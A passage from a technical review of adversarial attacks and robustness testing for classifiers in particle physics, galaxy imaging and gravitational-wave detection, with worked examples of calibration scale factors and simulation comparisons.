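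The smallest network, with about 7,000 adjustable parameters compared with about 100,000 and 400,000 for the other two, lost the largest share of its efficiency. Flek, Jungs and colleagues suggest that a network with a few dominant inputs has little else to rely on when those inputs shift, while combining many tracks dilutes the effect. But the three networks do different tasks under different limits, so the tests cannot isolate the effect of size. Nachman and Shimmin compared two networks on one task and found that the one with more inputs was more vulnerable, though their attack had to preserve a quantity that the other network depended on.

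The limits in the third test are also hard to defend. The team assigned an uncertainty of 4% to a track's momentum along one axis perpendicular to the beam and 0.1% along the other, which it restricted to avoid distorting the momentum balance. In a real detector, an error in a track's curvature changes both components by the same percentage.

### Why one attack fools most events and another only a few

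CONSERVAttack can change an event by more than its measurement error. For example, it could move 1,000 jets from 50 to 100 GeV and another 1,000 from 100 to 50 GeV without changing the momentum histogram. Flek, Jungs and colleagues let a 50 GeV jet rise to at most 53 GeV, so only events with scores already close to the classification threshold can cross it. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, signal and background are equally common near the threshold, and the permitted changes can move a score by 0.03, then about 3% of events will change class. Doubling the assumed uncertainties would roughly double that figure.

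A limit on the whole sample may rule out very little. In an extreme case, if a sample has equal numbers of signal and background events and each signal event swaps measurements with a background event, all histograms and correlations for the whole sample stay exactly the same, but a good classifier now gets most events wrong. Bechtle and colleagues calculate $D_{JS}$ and $\Delta_F$ over a whole dataset, such as the test set, so their limits would not exclude such a swap unless they were applied to signal and background separately.

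| Attack | Limit on each event | What the sample must preserve | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second network (Nachman and Shimmin) | 2% in momentum, 0.02 in angular coordinates | Score, mass and momentum of background jets | Significance 25% or 15% lower |
| CONSERVAttack (Bechtle and colleagues) | None based on measurement error | Histograms and linear correlations | Fooling ratio 0.89 or 0.675 |
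| Uncertainty-constrained attack (Flek, Jungs and colleagues) | Three standard deviations per input | Histograms, with linear correlations checked afterwards | Fooling ratio 2–3% |

The last attack gives the most relevant number for how much imperfect measurement could affect a result. It does not cover errors in the simulated physics, which can be larger than the measurement uncertainty. For example, a simulation may put too few particles in gluon jets, and those particles are missing however well the detector measures the others. CONSERVAttack can explore larger changes, but many of the events it produces may not correspond to any plausible fault.

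### Could a real error depend on the true class?

The attacks by Bechtle and colleagues and by Flek, Jungs and colleagues both use each event's true class to push signal events towards the background and background events towards the signal. A detector fault cannot depend on the true class directly. If a fault moved all events near the threshold in one direction, it would act much like a change of threshold. Signal efficiency and background acceptance would rise or fall together, and the AUC would hardly change.

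A detector fault can still affect the classes unequally if they differ in the property it distorts. For example, misaligned sensors near the collision point matter more for b-jets, because the b-tagger relies on small displacements of their tracks. Nachman and Shimmin's second network can represent such faults because it applies the same rule to all jets but can respond to features that are more common in signal jets. Its 25% effect shows that an attack can do considerable harm without using each jet's label.

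The simulation is a more likely source of class-dependent errors because it describes the physics of each class separately. *Performance versus Resilience in Modern Quark-Gluon Tagging* (Butter, Dillon and colleagues, 2022) compared quark and gluon jets from three standard simulation programs, Pythia, Sherpa and Herwig. The programs broadly agreed on the number of particles in quark jets but differed markedly for gluon jets, where the distribution peaked at around 40 particles in Herwig and at 45–50 in Pythia. Herwig's gluon jets therefore look more like quark jets, which is the shift an attacker would choose.

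A tagger that Butter and colleagues trained on Pythia had an AUC of 0.900 on Pythia jets and 0.804 on Herwig jets. A tagger trained on Herwig reached 0.833 on Herwig jets. About 0.07 of the drop therefore arises because the two kinds of jet are harder to tell apart in Herwig, and only about 0.03 because the first tagger was trained on Pythia. If nature resembled Herwig, physicists who used Pythia to estimate the tagger's efficiency would make an error that reflects the whole drop. For comparison, the attack by Flek, Jungs and colleagues lowered the AUC of their quark–gluon tagger by 0.012.

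Butter and colleagues left out detector effects, which may blur some of the difference between the two predictions, and the real particle count may lie between them. Their result still makes class-dependent mismodelling a realistic concern. Unlike an attack, this mismodelling shifts all gluon jets in a similar way instead of making the most harmful change to each. Physicists could also see it in a histogram of particle counts if they had a pure sample of gluon jets.

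### Checking the classifier's own output

To test whether their altered events could be recognised, Flek, Jungs and colleagues trained another network to separate them from unaltered signal events. In the first test, its AUC was 0.495 ± 0.002, no better than guessing. But the two samples did differ, because the original classifier accepted 60% of one and 58% of the other. Using those decisions alone to tell the samples apart would give an AUC of 0.51, so the new network missed a difference that showed up in the original classifier's output.

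Physicists can use this evidence by comparing the distribution of a classifier's scores in simulation and data. Bechtle and colleagues note that experiments typically make this comparison in validation regions, but CONSERVAttack does not limit how much the scores can change. The comparison would expose an attack like the one on the ring, which moves background events into the signal class but no signal events into the background class.

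In a mixed sample, the changes can cancel, as in the earlier counting example, where 200 extra background events would exactly replace 200 lost signal events. Nachman and Shimmin's second network passes the check for a different reason, because they trained it to preserve the scores of background jets, and the signal jets whose scores changed were mostly in the hidden region.

The check therefore works best on samples dominated by one class, which don't exist for a new particle. Detecting a drop in efficiency from 60% to 58% at three standard deviations takes about 5,400 pure signal events, assuming that the simulated efficiency has no uncertainty. For b-jets, ATLAS already measures the efficiency to 0.9% in the best interval, so the same relative loss of 3.3% would show up in the scale factor there.

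Scores can also show which faults in the inputs matter. *Modern jet flavour tagging in hadronic Z decays with archived ALEPH data* (2026) applies a current method to old data from ALEPH, a detector at the electron–positron collider that preceded the LHC. Several inputs disagree visibly between simulation and data, including the numbers of photons and neutral hadrons per jet and the energy that charged particles lose along their tracks. The scores for bottom and charm quarks still agree well, but the score for strange quarks agrees less well because the tagger uses these inputs mainly to recognise strange quarks. Checking the inputs alone would not have shown this difference between the quarks.

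When no pure sample exists, physicists can sometimes separate the classes statistically. The ATLAS Collaboration did this with pairs of jets in *Performance and calibration of quark/gluon-jet taggers* (2023). The jet closer to the beam direction is more often a quark jet, and the more central one is more often a gluon jet. Physicists can take the fraction of quark jets in each group from simulation, then solve two equations for the score distributions of pure quark and gluon jets in the data.

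Suppose that 70% of the forward jets and 50% of the central jets are quark jets, and that the tagger accepts 50% of the forward group and 46% of the central one. If $Q$ and $G$ are the accepted fractions of quark and gluon jets, then

$$0.7\,Q + 0.3\,G = 0.50, \qquad 0.5\,Q + 0.5\,G = 0.46$$

The solution is $Q=0.56$ and $G=0.36$. The method assumes that a quark jet looks the same in both groups. The detector is not uniform, so ATLAS reweighted the central jets to make this approximately true. The distributions extracted from data and from Pythia then agreed to within 25%.

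This separation could reveal a class-dependent error as large as the difference between Pythia and Herwig, but smaller errors are harder to find. In the example, an error of one percentage point in the forward group's accepted fraction changes $Q$ by 2.5 points, more than the 1.3 points by which the attack by Flek, Jungs and colleagues lowered the efficiency for quark jets.

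## Testing classifiers of telescope images and gravitational-wave signals

Astronomers know many of the faults that can affect their images, so they can add each one to a test image and see whether the classification changes. An adversarial attack is useful when a fault can take too many forms to test each one, such as a bad pixel that could have any position and brightness. Gravitational-wave detectors have a similar problem, because short bursts of instrumental noise vary widely and some look like signals.

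### Disturbances to test

| Disturbance | What it imitates | A simple test |
|---|---|---|
| Photon noise | A shorter exposure or a brighter sky | Redraw the photon count in each pixel |
| Blurring | Turbulent air or imperfect optics | Spread each pixel's light over its neighbours, then add noise |
| Compression | Rounding when software stores or transmits images | Compress the image and restore it |
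| Dead pixel | A failed element of the camera | Set one pixel to zero in the individual exposures |
| Cosmic ray | A charged particle that hits the camera | Add a sharp spot or streak to one exposure |
| Change of telescope | Different filters, pixel sizes and sensitivity | Compare images of the same galaxies from two surveys |

Photon noise follows a simple rule. If a galaxy sends $s$ photons per second to a pixel and the sky sends $b$, then after an exposure of $t$ seconds the ratio of signal to noise is

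$$\frac{st}{\sqrt{(s+b)\,t}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s+b}}\,\sqrt{t}$$

Cutting the exposure to a tenth therefore makes the noise $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2, times larger relative to the signal.

To imitate blurring, testers usually average each pixel with its neighbours, using weights that fall off with distance as a Gaussian of width $\epsilon$. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) applies this kind of blur to galaxy images. The widths of successive blurs add in quadrature, so if an image already has a blur of 2 pixels and the tester wants 2.5, the extra blur should be $\sqrt{2.5^2-2^2} = 1.5$ pixels. The atmosphere blurs the light before the camera adds noise, so blurring a finished image also smooths its noise and makes the test too easy.

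Simulations often include noise and blurring but leave out rarer faults. *From Observation to Ground Truth* (2026), which covers removing noise from galaxy images, models photon noise, blurring and an uneven sky, but not detector defects or cosmic rays.

### Training on ten years of data and testing on one

In *DeepAdversaries*, Ćiprijanović and colleagues simulated how galaxies from the IllustrisTNG simulation would look in the Rubin Observatory's ten-year survey. They sorted the galaxies into spirals, ellipticals and mergers by how unevenly the light is spread among the pixels and how far the brightest fifth of it lies from the centre. They therefore labelled mergers by appearance, whereas La Marca and colleagues used each simulated galaxy's actual merger history.

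The simulation provided 14,312 spirals, 8,151 ellipticals and only 2,542 mergers. The team flipped and rotated the mergers to obtain 12,710 merger images, then randomly divided all the images into training, validation and test sets. Copies of the same merger could therefore end up in both the training and test sets, which may make the networks look better at recognising mergers than they are.

Each galaxy had two images, one with the noise expected after ten years of observations and one with the noise expected after one year. The team trained two networks on the ten-year images and tested them on both kinds.

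| Network | Adjustable parameters | Accuracy, ten-year noise | Accuracy, one-year noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, a standard image network | 11.2 million | 72% | 43% |
| ConvNet, a simpler network | 1.2 million | 70% | 48% |

About 41% of the images show spirals, so a program that always answered "spiral" would be almost as accurate on the noisy images as ResNet18. In a random sample of 250 test galaxies, ResNet18 classified 88% of the noisy versions as mergers. If 36% of those galaxies were mergers, as in the full set, the network must have misclassified at least 81% of the non-mergers as mergers, which would make any measured merger fraction meaningless.

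Ćiprijanović and colleagues do not explain why the network classifies noisy galaxies as mergers. They note that where a network places unfamiliar data in its internal representation can be very unpredictable. A different network might therefore have classified the noisy galaxies as spirals, so testers should check the errors for each class as well as the overall accuracy.

The mismatch in this test is larger than most astronomers would allow, because they know a survey's exposure time and can simulate the right amount of noise. They can also use domain adaptation, which raised ResNet18's accuracy on the noisy images to 66%. A more useful test would measure how quickly accuracy falls when the simulated noise is slightly wrong.

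In *E(2) Equivariant Neural Networks for Robust Galaxy Morphology Classification*, Pandya, Patel and colleagues (2023) used 17,736 real galaxy images that volunteers had sorted into ten classes, and added photon noise equal to 25%, 50% or 75% of an image's total signal. An ordinary convolutional network was 84.8% accurate without added noise, and 81.9%, 66.4% and 16.1% accurate at the three noise levels. Accuracy fell by about three percentage points at the first level and by about fifty between the second and third, so a result at one extreme noise level is a poor guide to the effect of a small error. The noise percentages are also hard to convert into exposure times, so this test is less directly useful for planning a survey than a comparison of one year of observations with ten.

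### Searching for one harmful pixel

Ćiprijanović and colleagues also looked for single pixels that would change a galaxy's class. An exhaustive search would be slow because their images have 100 × 100 pixels in three colours. Trying just ten brightness levels per colour at every position would mean running the network ten million times for each galaxy.

They instead used *differential evolution*, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) introduced this version of the attack in *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks*. It works as follows:

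1. Create 400 random candidates. Each consists of five numbers: the pixel's row and column and its new brightness in three colours.
2. For each candidate, make a rival from three others chosen at random, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, using the standard rule $x_1 + 0.5\,(x_2 - x_3)$. If their columns are 40, 60 and 50, the rival's column is 45.
3. Change the image as the rival specifies and run the network. If the rival does more to raise the score of the wrong class (or lower that of the right one), it replaces the candidate.
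4. Repeat until the class changes or the search reaches its limit.

The candidates start far apart, so the differences between them are large and the search takes large steps across the image. The steps shrink as the candidates converge on a promising pixel. The method uses only the network's scores, so it also works on classifiers that provide no gradient.

Ćiprijanović and colleagues allowed the attack up to 80 rounds on each of 150 galaxies. They report that 136 galaxies changed class for both the ordinary ResNet18 and a version trained with domain adaptation, so the attack succeeded against the ordinary network for at least 136 of the 150 galaxies (91%). At an accuracy of 72%, that network would have misclassified about 42 of 150 random galaxies before the attack, so the 136 probably include some that were already misclassified.

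Pandya and colleagues got a very different result in 2023. Their search, which used 400 candidates and up to 200 rounds per image, fooled the ordinary network on only 3.6% of 3,542 test images. It fooled networks with built-in rotational symmetry on 1.75–3.6%.

| Images | Search | Share of images fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 150 simulated galaxies (Ćiprijanović and colleagues) | Differential evolution, up to 80 rounds | At least 91% |
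| 3,542 real galaxies (Pandya and colleagues) | Differential evolution, up to 200 rounds | 3.6% |
| Small everyday photographs, three networks (Su and colleagues) | Differential evolution, up to 100 rounds | 64–73% |
| The same kind of photographs and networks | 100 random pixel changes per image | 16–50% |

A weaker search is unlikely to explain the difference between the two galaxy tests, because Pandya and colleagues allowed more rounds. Their network was more accurate, so its images may have been farther from a class boundary. It also shrinks images by averaging neighbouring pixels, which dilutes a single bright pixel, whereas ConvNet preserves that pixel by keeping the largest value in each small block. ConvNet was about as vulnerable as ResNet18, with 134 galaxies that changed class under both kinds of training. The tests also differ in their images, classes and training, and neither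 isolates one cause. A tester therefore can't assume that either 91% or 3.6% will apply to a new classifier.

### Does a harmful pixel resemble an instrument fault?

Ćiprijanović, Perdue and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of deep learning algorithms in astronomy*, use the one-pixel attack to represent compression errors, camera faults and cosmic rays. However, the attack selects the pixel that does the most harm, and these errors are not targeted in that way.

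For one of the three networks Su and colleagues tested, a random search of 100 changes found at least one harmful change for 15.6% of images, while differential evolution succeeded for 63.5%. For another, the figures were 49.7% and 68.7%. Harmful pixels can therefore be quite common, but the random search had 100 chances per image. If all images were equally vulnerable, a 49.7% success rate in 100 tries would mean that a single random change succeeds about 0.7% of the time. The true average could be higher if some images are much easier to fool than others.

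These photographs have 1,024 pixels, about a tenth as many as the images of simulated galaxies. Su and colleagues also attacked a network that classifies photographs of about 50,000 pixels and succeeded on 16% of them.

Astronomers' image processing further weakens many real faults. The Rubin Observatory combines 30-second exposures, and at the exposure times that Ćiprijanović and colleagues assumed, a ten-year image in red light combines 184 of them. Even if the software fails to remove a cosmic ray from one exposure, averaging makes it 184 times fainter. The cosmic ray also affects only one colour, because the telescope takes each colour in a separate exposure, whereas Su and colleagues' attack can change all three. Before passing an image to the network, Ćiprijanović and colleagues limited the brightest 0.1% of its pixels, about ten per colour, to a common maximum. A cosmic ray in the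 raw image would go through this step, but the attack changes the network's input afterwards.

A one-pixel attack is a poor model of compression, which usually makes small, related changes to many pixels. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) points out that a network can be vulnerable to small changes across a whole image but not to a change in one pixel, or the reverse. Running the classifier on test images that have been compressed and restored is easy and directly measures the effect of compression.

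An optimised pixel is therefore a worst case. To estimate how often a real fault changes the class, a tester can add faults with realistic positions and brightnesses to the individual exposures and process them as usual. If 3,000 galaxies with one random fault each produce no changes of class, the true rate is below 0.1% at 95% confidence. This test takes 3,000 evaluations, whereas the attack by Pandya and colleagues could use 80,000 on a single image.

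The tester must then multiply the chance that a fault changes the class by how often the fault occurs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one galaxy image in 20 contains an uncorrected fault and one fault in 1,000 changes the class. One galaxy in 20,000 would then be misclassified because of a bad pixel. The one-pixel result in *DeepAdversaries* is more striking, but the 29-point fall in accuracy from noise is more important because noise affects every image.

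### When a network measures instead of classifying

A disturbance changes a classifier's decision only if it pushes the score across the threshold, but any change in the output of a network that estimates a number changes the result. Horowitz and Melchior (2022), in *Plausible Adversarial Attacks on Direct Parameter Inference Models in Astrophysics*, attacked a network that uses simulated maps of dark matter to estimate matter's share of the universe's total energy density and how strongly that matter clumps.

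Researchers altered maps of matter using a ten-step version of the fast gradient sign method, then tried a more realistic fault that shifts the densest parts of a map relative to the rest by a fixed amount, as a miscalibrated detector or an unknown effect of gas in galaxy clusters might do. Both changes altered the map's *power spectrum*, the standard measure of how much matter clumps on each scale, by less than 0.1%. But they moved the network's estimates by about two standard deviations, enough for physicists to wrongly suspect new physics.

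The average shift was probably somewhat smaller. Horowitz and Melchior compared the network's probability distributions before and after each change using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which averaged 1.05 for the attack and 0.98 for the realistic fault. If the widths of the distributions stay the same, the divergence is half the square of the shift measured in standard deviations, so both values correspond to a typical shift of about 1.4.

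Horowitz and Melchior adjusted the shape of the realistic fault by hand until it misled the network without being visible, so this fault isn't random either. They also did not look for faults that would mislead a power-spectrum analysis but not the network. Their result still shows that a harmful change can follow one simple rule across a whole map rather than being set separately for each pixel.

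### Inputs that look like gravitational waves to a network

LIGO measures gravitational waves with two detectors, one in Hanford, Washington, and one in Livingston, Louisiana. Two black holes spiraling together produce a *chirp*, an oscillation that becomes faster and stronger until they merge. The standard search method, *matched filtering*, compares the data with a large set of simulated chirps. Its main difficulty is *glitches*, short bursts of instrumental noise that can occur several times a minute. One common type, the "blip", resembles the signal from merging intermediate-mass black holes.

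In *Convolutional neural networks*, Gebhard, Kilbertus and colleagues (2019) trained a network on real LIGO noise, adding simulated chirps to three quarters of the examples. The network found 89% of the simulated chirps in the test data, with one false alarm every 19.5 minutes on average. It also found all ten black-hole mergers known at the time, although its training noise came only from the first of the two observing runs in which they occurred.

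To test what the network had learned, the team then took three seconds of pure noise and chose a desired output, a signal lasting a tenth of a second. Over 256 rounds, they used the gradient to adjust the noise until the network produced that output. If the network responded only to gravitational waves, the pattern added to the noise should have looked like a chirp.

Some of the patterns looked like a gravitational-wave signal, but others did not visibly resemble one. The attack also worked under conditions that no real signal could meet. In one case, the data could never be negative, although a gravitational wave oscillates around zero. In another, the data had to be exactly zero for a quarter of a second around the time of the supposed signal.

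Gebhard and colleagues acknowledge that a working detector would never produce these extreme inputs. They are more concerned about the examples in which a small addition to ordinary noise was enough to mislead the classifier. They recommend estimating how often such patterns could occur by chance, and warn that the noise's properties change from hour to hour.

### What a second detector protects against

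A gravitational wave reaches the two LIGO sites at most about 10 milliseconds apart. A standard search looks for signals in each detector separately, then keeps only pairs that match the same simulated chirp at compatible times. Gebhard and colleagues' network takes both recordings as one input, and their attack changed the two together. The altered recordings therefore did not have to pass a separate check that the detectors' signals matched.

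The time requirement alone removes most false alarms. Suppose that each detector produces false alarms at random times at a rate $R$, and that the search accepts pairs up to $\tau$ apart. The rate of accidental pairs is

$$2\,\tau R^2$$

If each detector had one false alarm a minute and the two signals had to arrive within 11 milliseconds of each other, an accidental pair would occur about every 45 hours. Requiring the two signals to have matching shapes would reduce the rate further.

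Physicists can also measure the remaining rate of accidental coincidences. They shift one detector's recording by more than a signal's travel time between the sites and repeat the search. No real signal can then appear in both recordings at compatible times, so any pair must be accidental. Using many different shifts gives them the equivalent of far more background data than the original observing time provides.

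Searching time-shifted data partly addresses the question that Gebhard and colleagues raised. The attack shows that misleading patterns exist, and the time-shifted search counts how often the detectors produce them. Nobody needs to know what the patterns look like, because the count comes from running the complete search on real noise.

The method assumes that disturbances at the two sites are independent. If a common cause affected both detectors, shifting the data would separate the two disturbances and they would not be counted. The method also measures only false alarms. A glitch in one detector can hide a real signal, and requiring a detection at both sites makes such losses more likely. If each detector had an independent 90% chance of registering a signal, both would register it only 81% of the time.

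Recent searches combine networks with these older checks. In *Improving the detection significance of gravitational wave transient searches with CNN models* (2025), a network lowers the rank of pairs that look like glitches, which made two existing searches more sensitive. It raised the significance of most real signals, but the exceptions included some that were hard to distinguish from blips. *MADGRAV* (2026) trains its networks on about a thousand loud accidental pairs from time-shifted data, so they learn from the false alarms that are hardest to reject. It also checks whether the two recordings agree when shifted by up to 11 milliseconds. A disturbance would need to produce similar waveforms at both sites to fool this search.

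To test for lost or distorted signals, researchers add glitches to data that contain a known signal. *Enhancing the reliability of machine learning for gravitational wave parameter estimation* (2025) uses artificial glitches at 50%, 80% and 100% of the signal's peak amplitude. *No Glitch in the Matrix* (2024) uses real glitches and a network that had not been trained on any. When the researchers subtracted the network's reconstruction of the signal, the remaining data closely resembled the original background noise.

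*Real-Time Multi-Mode Post-Merger Gravitational Wave Detection using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) adds 22 known types of glitch during training, at a rate of 30%. Leaving one type out of the training data and testing on it would help show how such a network handles a new type of glitch, which testing on the same 22 types would not.

### Surveys, alerts and pretrained models since 2025

Adversarial attacks on astronomical classifiers seem to have remained rare. *Deep learning from the crowd Fundamentals of morphological galaxy classification* (2026), an overview of the field, still cites work from 2023 when discussing them. Most newer tests instead check whether a network works with another telescope, incomplete data or a different kind of noise.

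In *SIDDA*, Pandya, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained networks on galaxy images from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey (SDSS) and tested them on images that the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) project uses. They chose 40,000 images from each, in six classes. The DESI images include galaxies up to two magnitudes (about six times) fainter and use a different set of three colour filters. This test is more realistic than adding noise to a simulation, but it changes the galaxies as well as the instrument, so a drop in accuracy could come from the telescope, the filters or the larger number of faint and distant galaxies.

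Images of the same galaxies from two surveys would separate these causes. *Learning What's Real* (2026) uses such pairs to train a model that represents the galaxy and the instrument separately. A simpler use would be to count how often a classifier gives the two images different classes. This would require no labels, but it would miss cases where the classifier makes the same mistake on both images.

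Surveys that look for changes in the sky need to classify objects quickly. Software compares new images with old ones, and a *real–bogus classifier* separates genuine changes from artefacts, including those caused by instrument faults. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) warns that a classifier trained for one telescope may not work on another. The Rubin Observatory will produce too many detections for people to check by hand, so the resulting misclassifications could go unnoticed.

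Later classifiers have to identify a genuine object while its light curve is still incomplete. A public challenge, PLAsTiCC, supplied 8,000 training objects and 3.5 million complete light curves for testing, averaging about 130 measurements each. Its successor, ELAsTiCC, streamed simulated measurements as they would arrive from the telescope, and classifiers had to update their answers as the data came in. *Beyond the Final Label* (2026) describes ELAsTiCC as a stress test of the whole real-time system. It would also be a good setting for an attack, because one faulty measurement among the first three or four could affect a decision much more than one among 130.

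Astronomers have also begun to use large pretrained models, which turn an image into a list of numbers that a small classifier can use. *Gestalt* (2026) combines 22 of these models, from eight families, to represent galaxies. Only one family was trained on astronomical data. The others are general-purpose models, and there is some evidence that such models are fragile. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six models from OpenAI and Meta with nine kinds of image change, including compression and altered brightness. They found that the models were generally not robust and that the changes also made classifiers built on them less accurate. Because the study was not about galaxies, it gives astronomers a reason to test these models in their own work but does not estimate the errors they would find.

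*Cross-simulator transfer with foundation-model summaries* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for estimating physical quantities from simulated radio maps of the early universe. When the maps came from a new simulator and also contained added noise, a pretrained model left unchanged was more accurate than a competing network retrained on the noisy data. The noise did not include errors in the telescope's calibration or in the removal of foreground radio emission, both of which affect real maps.

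Using many pretrained models together does not necessarily protect against instrument faults. *Gestalt* looks for information that all its models share, and interprets this as including instrumental effects as well as the physical properties of galaxies. If 22 models all respond to a telescope's blur, their agreement about a galaxy's class is weak evidence that the blur did not affect the classification.

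## Comparing simulation with real data, and one simulation with another

Attacks and artificial faults show how a classifier would respond to errors that may not exist. To find actual errors, physicists compare simulated events with recorded ones, or compare two simulations when they have no suitable recorded events.

### From histograms to scores

Physicists begin in a control region, where they plot each input of the classifier for real and simulated events and divide one histogram by the other, bin by bin. For example, *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector* found that the simulation reproduced the number of particles per jet well in a sample rich in top-quark pairs.

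They then compare the correlations between inputs. A tagger with 184 inputs has 184 × 183 / 2 = 16,836 pairs. Even if the simulation were perfect, chance would make about 45 of these correlations differ by more than three standard deviations. Physicists can recheck the suspicious pairs in a separate set of events, where most chance differences will disappear and real ones will remain. Checking pairs cannot rule out every harmful difference, as the earlier three-input example showed.

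Physicists also compare the classifier's scores on simulated and real data. *Performance and efficiency of a transformer-based quark/gluon jet tagger* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2025) describes a network that separates quark jets from gluon jets using up to 60 particles per jet. ATLAS trained it on 102 million jets from the simulation program Pythia. For central jets with transverse momenta of 800–1,100 GeV, the simulated scores peaked at the low end, where most gluon jets lie. This peak was only 60% as high in the real data.

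The sample may contain fewer gluon jets than the simulation predicts, or real gluon jets may look different from simulated ones. Only the second would change the tagger's efficiency. Physicists need a sample of known composition to tell the two apart.

### One scale factor and its error

ATLAS considers it impractical to correct every mismodelled input, according to *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS*, and measures the tagger's efficiencies directly. In an invented example, physicists select 20,000 jets from top-quark events, of which 80% are b-jets. The tagger accepts 11,080 jets in total. If it accepts 5% of the 4,000 other jets, or 200, the b-jet efficiency is

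$$\varepsilon_{\text{data}} = \frac{11{,}080-200}{16{,}000} = 0.680$$

The simulation predicts 0.700, so the scale factor is 0.680/0.700 = 0.971. Its error has three parts:

| Source of error | Assumed uncertainty | Effect on the scale factor |
|---|---|---|
| Limited number of jets | Chance variation | 0.5% |
| Share of b-jets in the sample | 80 ± 1% | 1.2% |
| Acceptance of other jets | 5 ± 1% | 0.4% |
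| Total, adding the squares | | 1.3% |

The result is 0.971 ± 0.013. Ten times as many jets would reduce the total error only from 1.3% to 1.2%, because most of it comes from the sample's composition. An analysis that requires two b-jets applies the factor twice, which gives 0.944. The relative error doubles to 2.7%, because an error in the factor affects both jets in the same way.

Simulation alone may not predict the composition accurately enough. *Simultaneous efficiency measurements of b- and c-jets in tt̄ events* (2026) uses top-quark pairs in which only one top quark produces a lepton. The fit increased the simulated b-jet background by 56%, with an uncertainty of about 22 percentage points. *Simultaneous probe of the charm and bottom quark Yukawa couplings* (2025) instead fits three samples together, each enriched in a different kind of jet, and obtains 30 scale factors for each momentum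 interval. Before the fit, the team scaled the total number of simulated jets to match the data, so that it could not mistake an error in the total for an error in efficiency.

Light jets need a different method because a good tagger rejects nearly all of them. If a sample of 100,000 jets contains 90,000 light jets and 5,000 b-jets, a tagger that accepts one light jet in 500 and 70% of b-jets will select 180 light jets and 3,500 b-jets. A 5% error in the number of selected b-jets would then be nearly as large as the whole light-jet count. ATLAS therefore transforms some track measurements to create a modified tagger that accepts fewer b-jets but about as many light jets. It measures the modified tagger's light-jet acceptance in events with a Z boson and extrapolates to the original tagger. The extrapolation is one of the largest sources of uncertainty.

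A scale factor is also specific to the simulation used to derive it. If another program predicted an efficiency of 0.66 in the example above, its scale factor would be 1.030. Applying 0.971 to that program's prediction instead would give 0.641, which is 5.7% too low. For its quark–gluon tagger, ATLAS provides additional factors of 0.9 to 1.2 for switching between simulations.

### When no sample is nearly pure

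ATLAS has no nearly pure samples of quark or gluon jets. The method described earlier, which compares forward and central jets, uses simulation to estimate the share of quark jets in each group. The 2025 ATLAS study also uses a method called *jet topics*, which depends less on simulation.

Jet topics looks for the score at which forward jets are rarest compared with central jets. If $p_F(x)$ and $p_C(x)$ are the distributions of the score $x$ in the two groups, the smallest ratio and the quark distribution are

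$$\kappa = \min_x \frac{p_F(x)}{p_C(x)}, \qquad p_q(x) = \frac{p_F(x)-\kappa\,p_C(x)}{1-\kappa}$$

In the earlier example, 70% of forward jets and 50% of central jets were quark jets. At a score that only gluon jets receive, the ratio is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The tagger accepted 50% of the forward group and 46% of the central group, so the accepted fraction of quark jets is (0.50 − 0.6 × 0.46)/0.4 = 0.56. This matches the earlier answer, but physicists can read the 0.6 from the data without knowing the quark fractions.

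The method fails if quark jets appear at every score. If they were a tenth as common as gluon jets at the most gluon-like score, before accounting for each group's mix of quark and gluon jets, the ratio would be 0.67 and the method would return 0.58. ATLAS found such overlap in most intervals and corrected for it using simulation. It also applied both methods to simulated jets, whose origin is known, and added any discrepancy to the uncertainty.

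At a threshold that accepts 50% of simulated quark jets, the scale factors for quark jets ranged from 0.88 to 1.30, with uncertainties of 10–70%. For gluon jets, ATLAS defines the scale factor as the ratio of the rejected fractions. These factors ranged from 0.61 to 1.05, with uncertainties of 10–95%. Using jet topics reduced the uncertainties by up to 20% in some regions. The factors are generally consistent with one, but where the uncertainty is 70%, even a large difference between data and simulation could go undetected.

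### Carrying the factor to the signal region

An analysis multiplies the efficiency simulated for its own sample by a scale factor from another sample:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{data}}^{\text{signal}} = SF \times \varepsilon_{\text{simulation}}^{\text{signal}}$$

Let $z$ be any property of a jet that the scale factor ignores, such as the distance to its nearest neighbour. The equation holds if the ratio of real to simulated efficiency is the same for every $z$, or if both samples have the same distribution of $z$. In the earlier example, neither condition was met, and the calibrated result was 5.6% too low.

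Momentum is a more obvious difference. Most jets in simulated top-quark pairs have transverse momenta below 250 GeV, while a heavy new particle could produce jets of several thousand GeV. At the threshold where GN2 accepts 70% of b-jets in simulated top-quark events, it accepts only 30% of b-jets between 250 and 6,000 GeV. *Measurement of the b-jet identification efficiency in dileptonic tt̄ events* reports that even in top-quark events, the statistical uncertainty grows above 140 GeV. At higher momenta, physicists have to extrapolate. *Measurement of tt̄ production in association with additional b-jets* (2024) includes an uncertainty for this extrapolation and finds the effect of that uncertainty by varying the scale factors and repeating the calculation.

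Physicists can test the assumption by measuring the same factor in two samples. ATLAS has now measured b-jet scale factors in top-quark pairs with one lepton and in pairs with two. Agreement would support the assumption, but both samples contain b-jets from top quarks, so a fault in simulating top-quark events could affect both measurements.

### Training on Pythia and testing on Herwig

When physicists cannot isolate certain jets in real data, they can use a second simulation as a substitute for the data. Nobody can calculate from first principles how quarks and gluons bind into hadrons, and simulation programs model this process in different ways. Pythia treats the force between quarks as a stretched string that breaks into hadrons, while Herwig first groups the quarks into clusters, which then decay. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section*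 (2026) points out that the two programs also model the preceding shower of quarks and gluons differently, so replacing one with the other changes both steps at once.

For quark–gluon taggers, the AUC drops from Pythia to Herwig mostly because Herwig jets are harder to classify. Butter and colleagues also tried every combination with Sherpa, and the table gives the AUCs.

| Tested on | Trained on Pythia | Trained on Sherpa | Trained on Herwig |
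|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.886 |
| Sherpa | 0.856 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Herwig | 0.804 | 0.820 | 0.833 |

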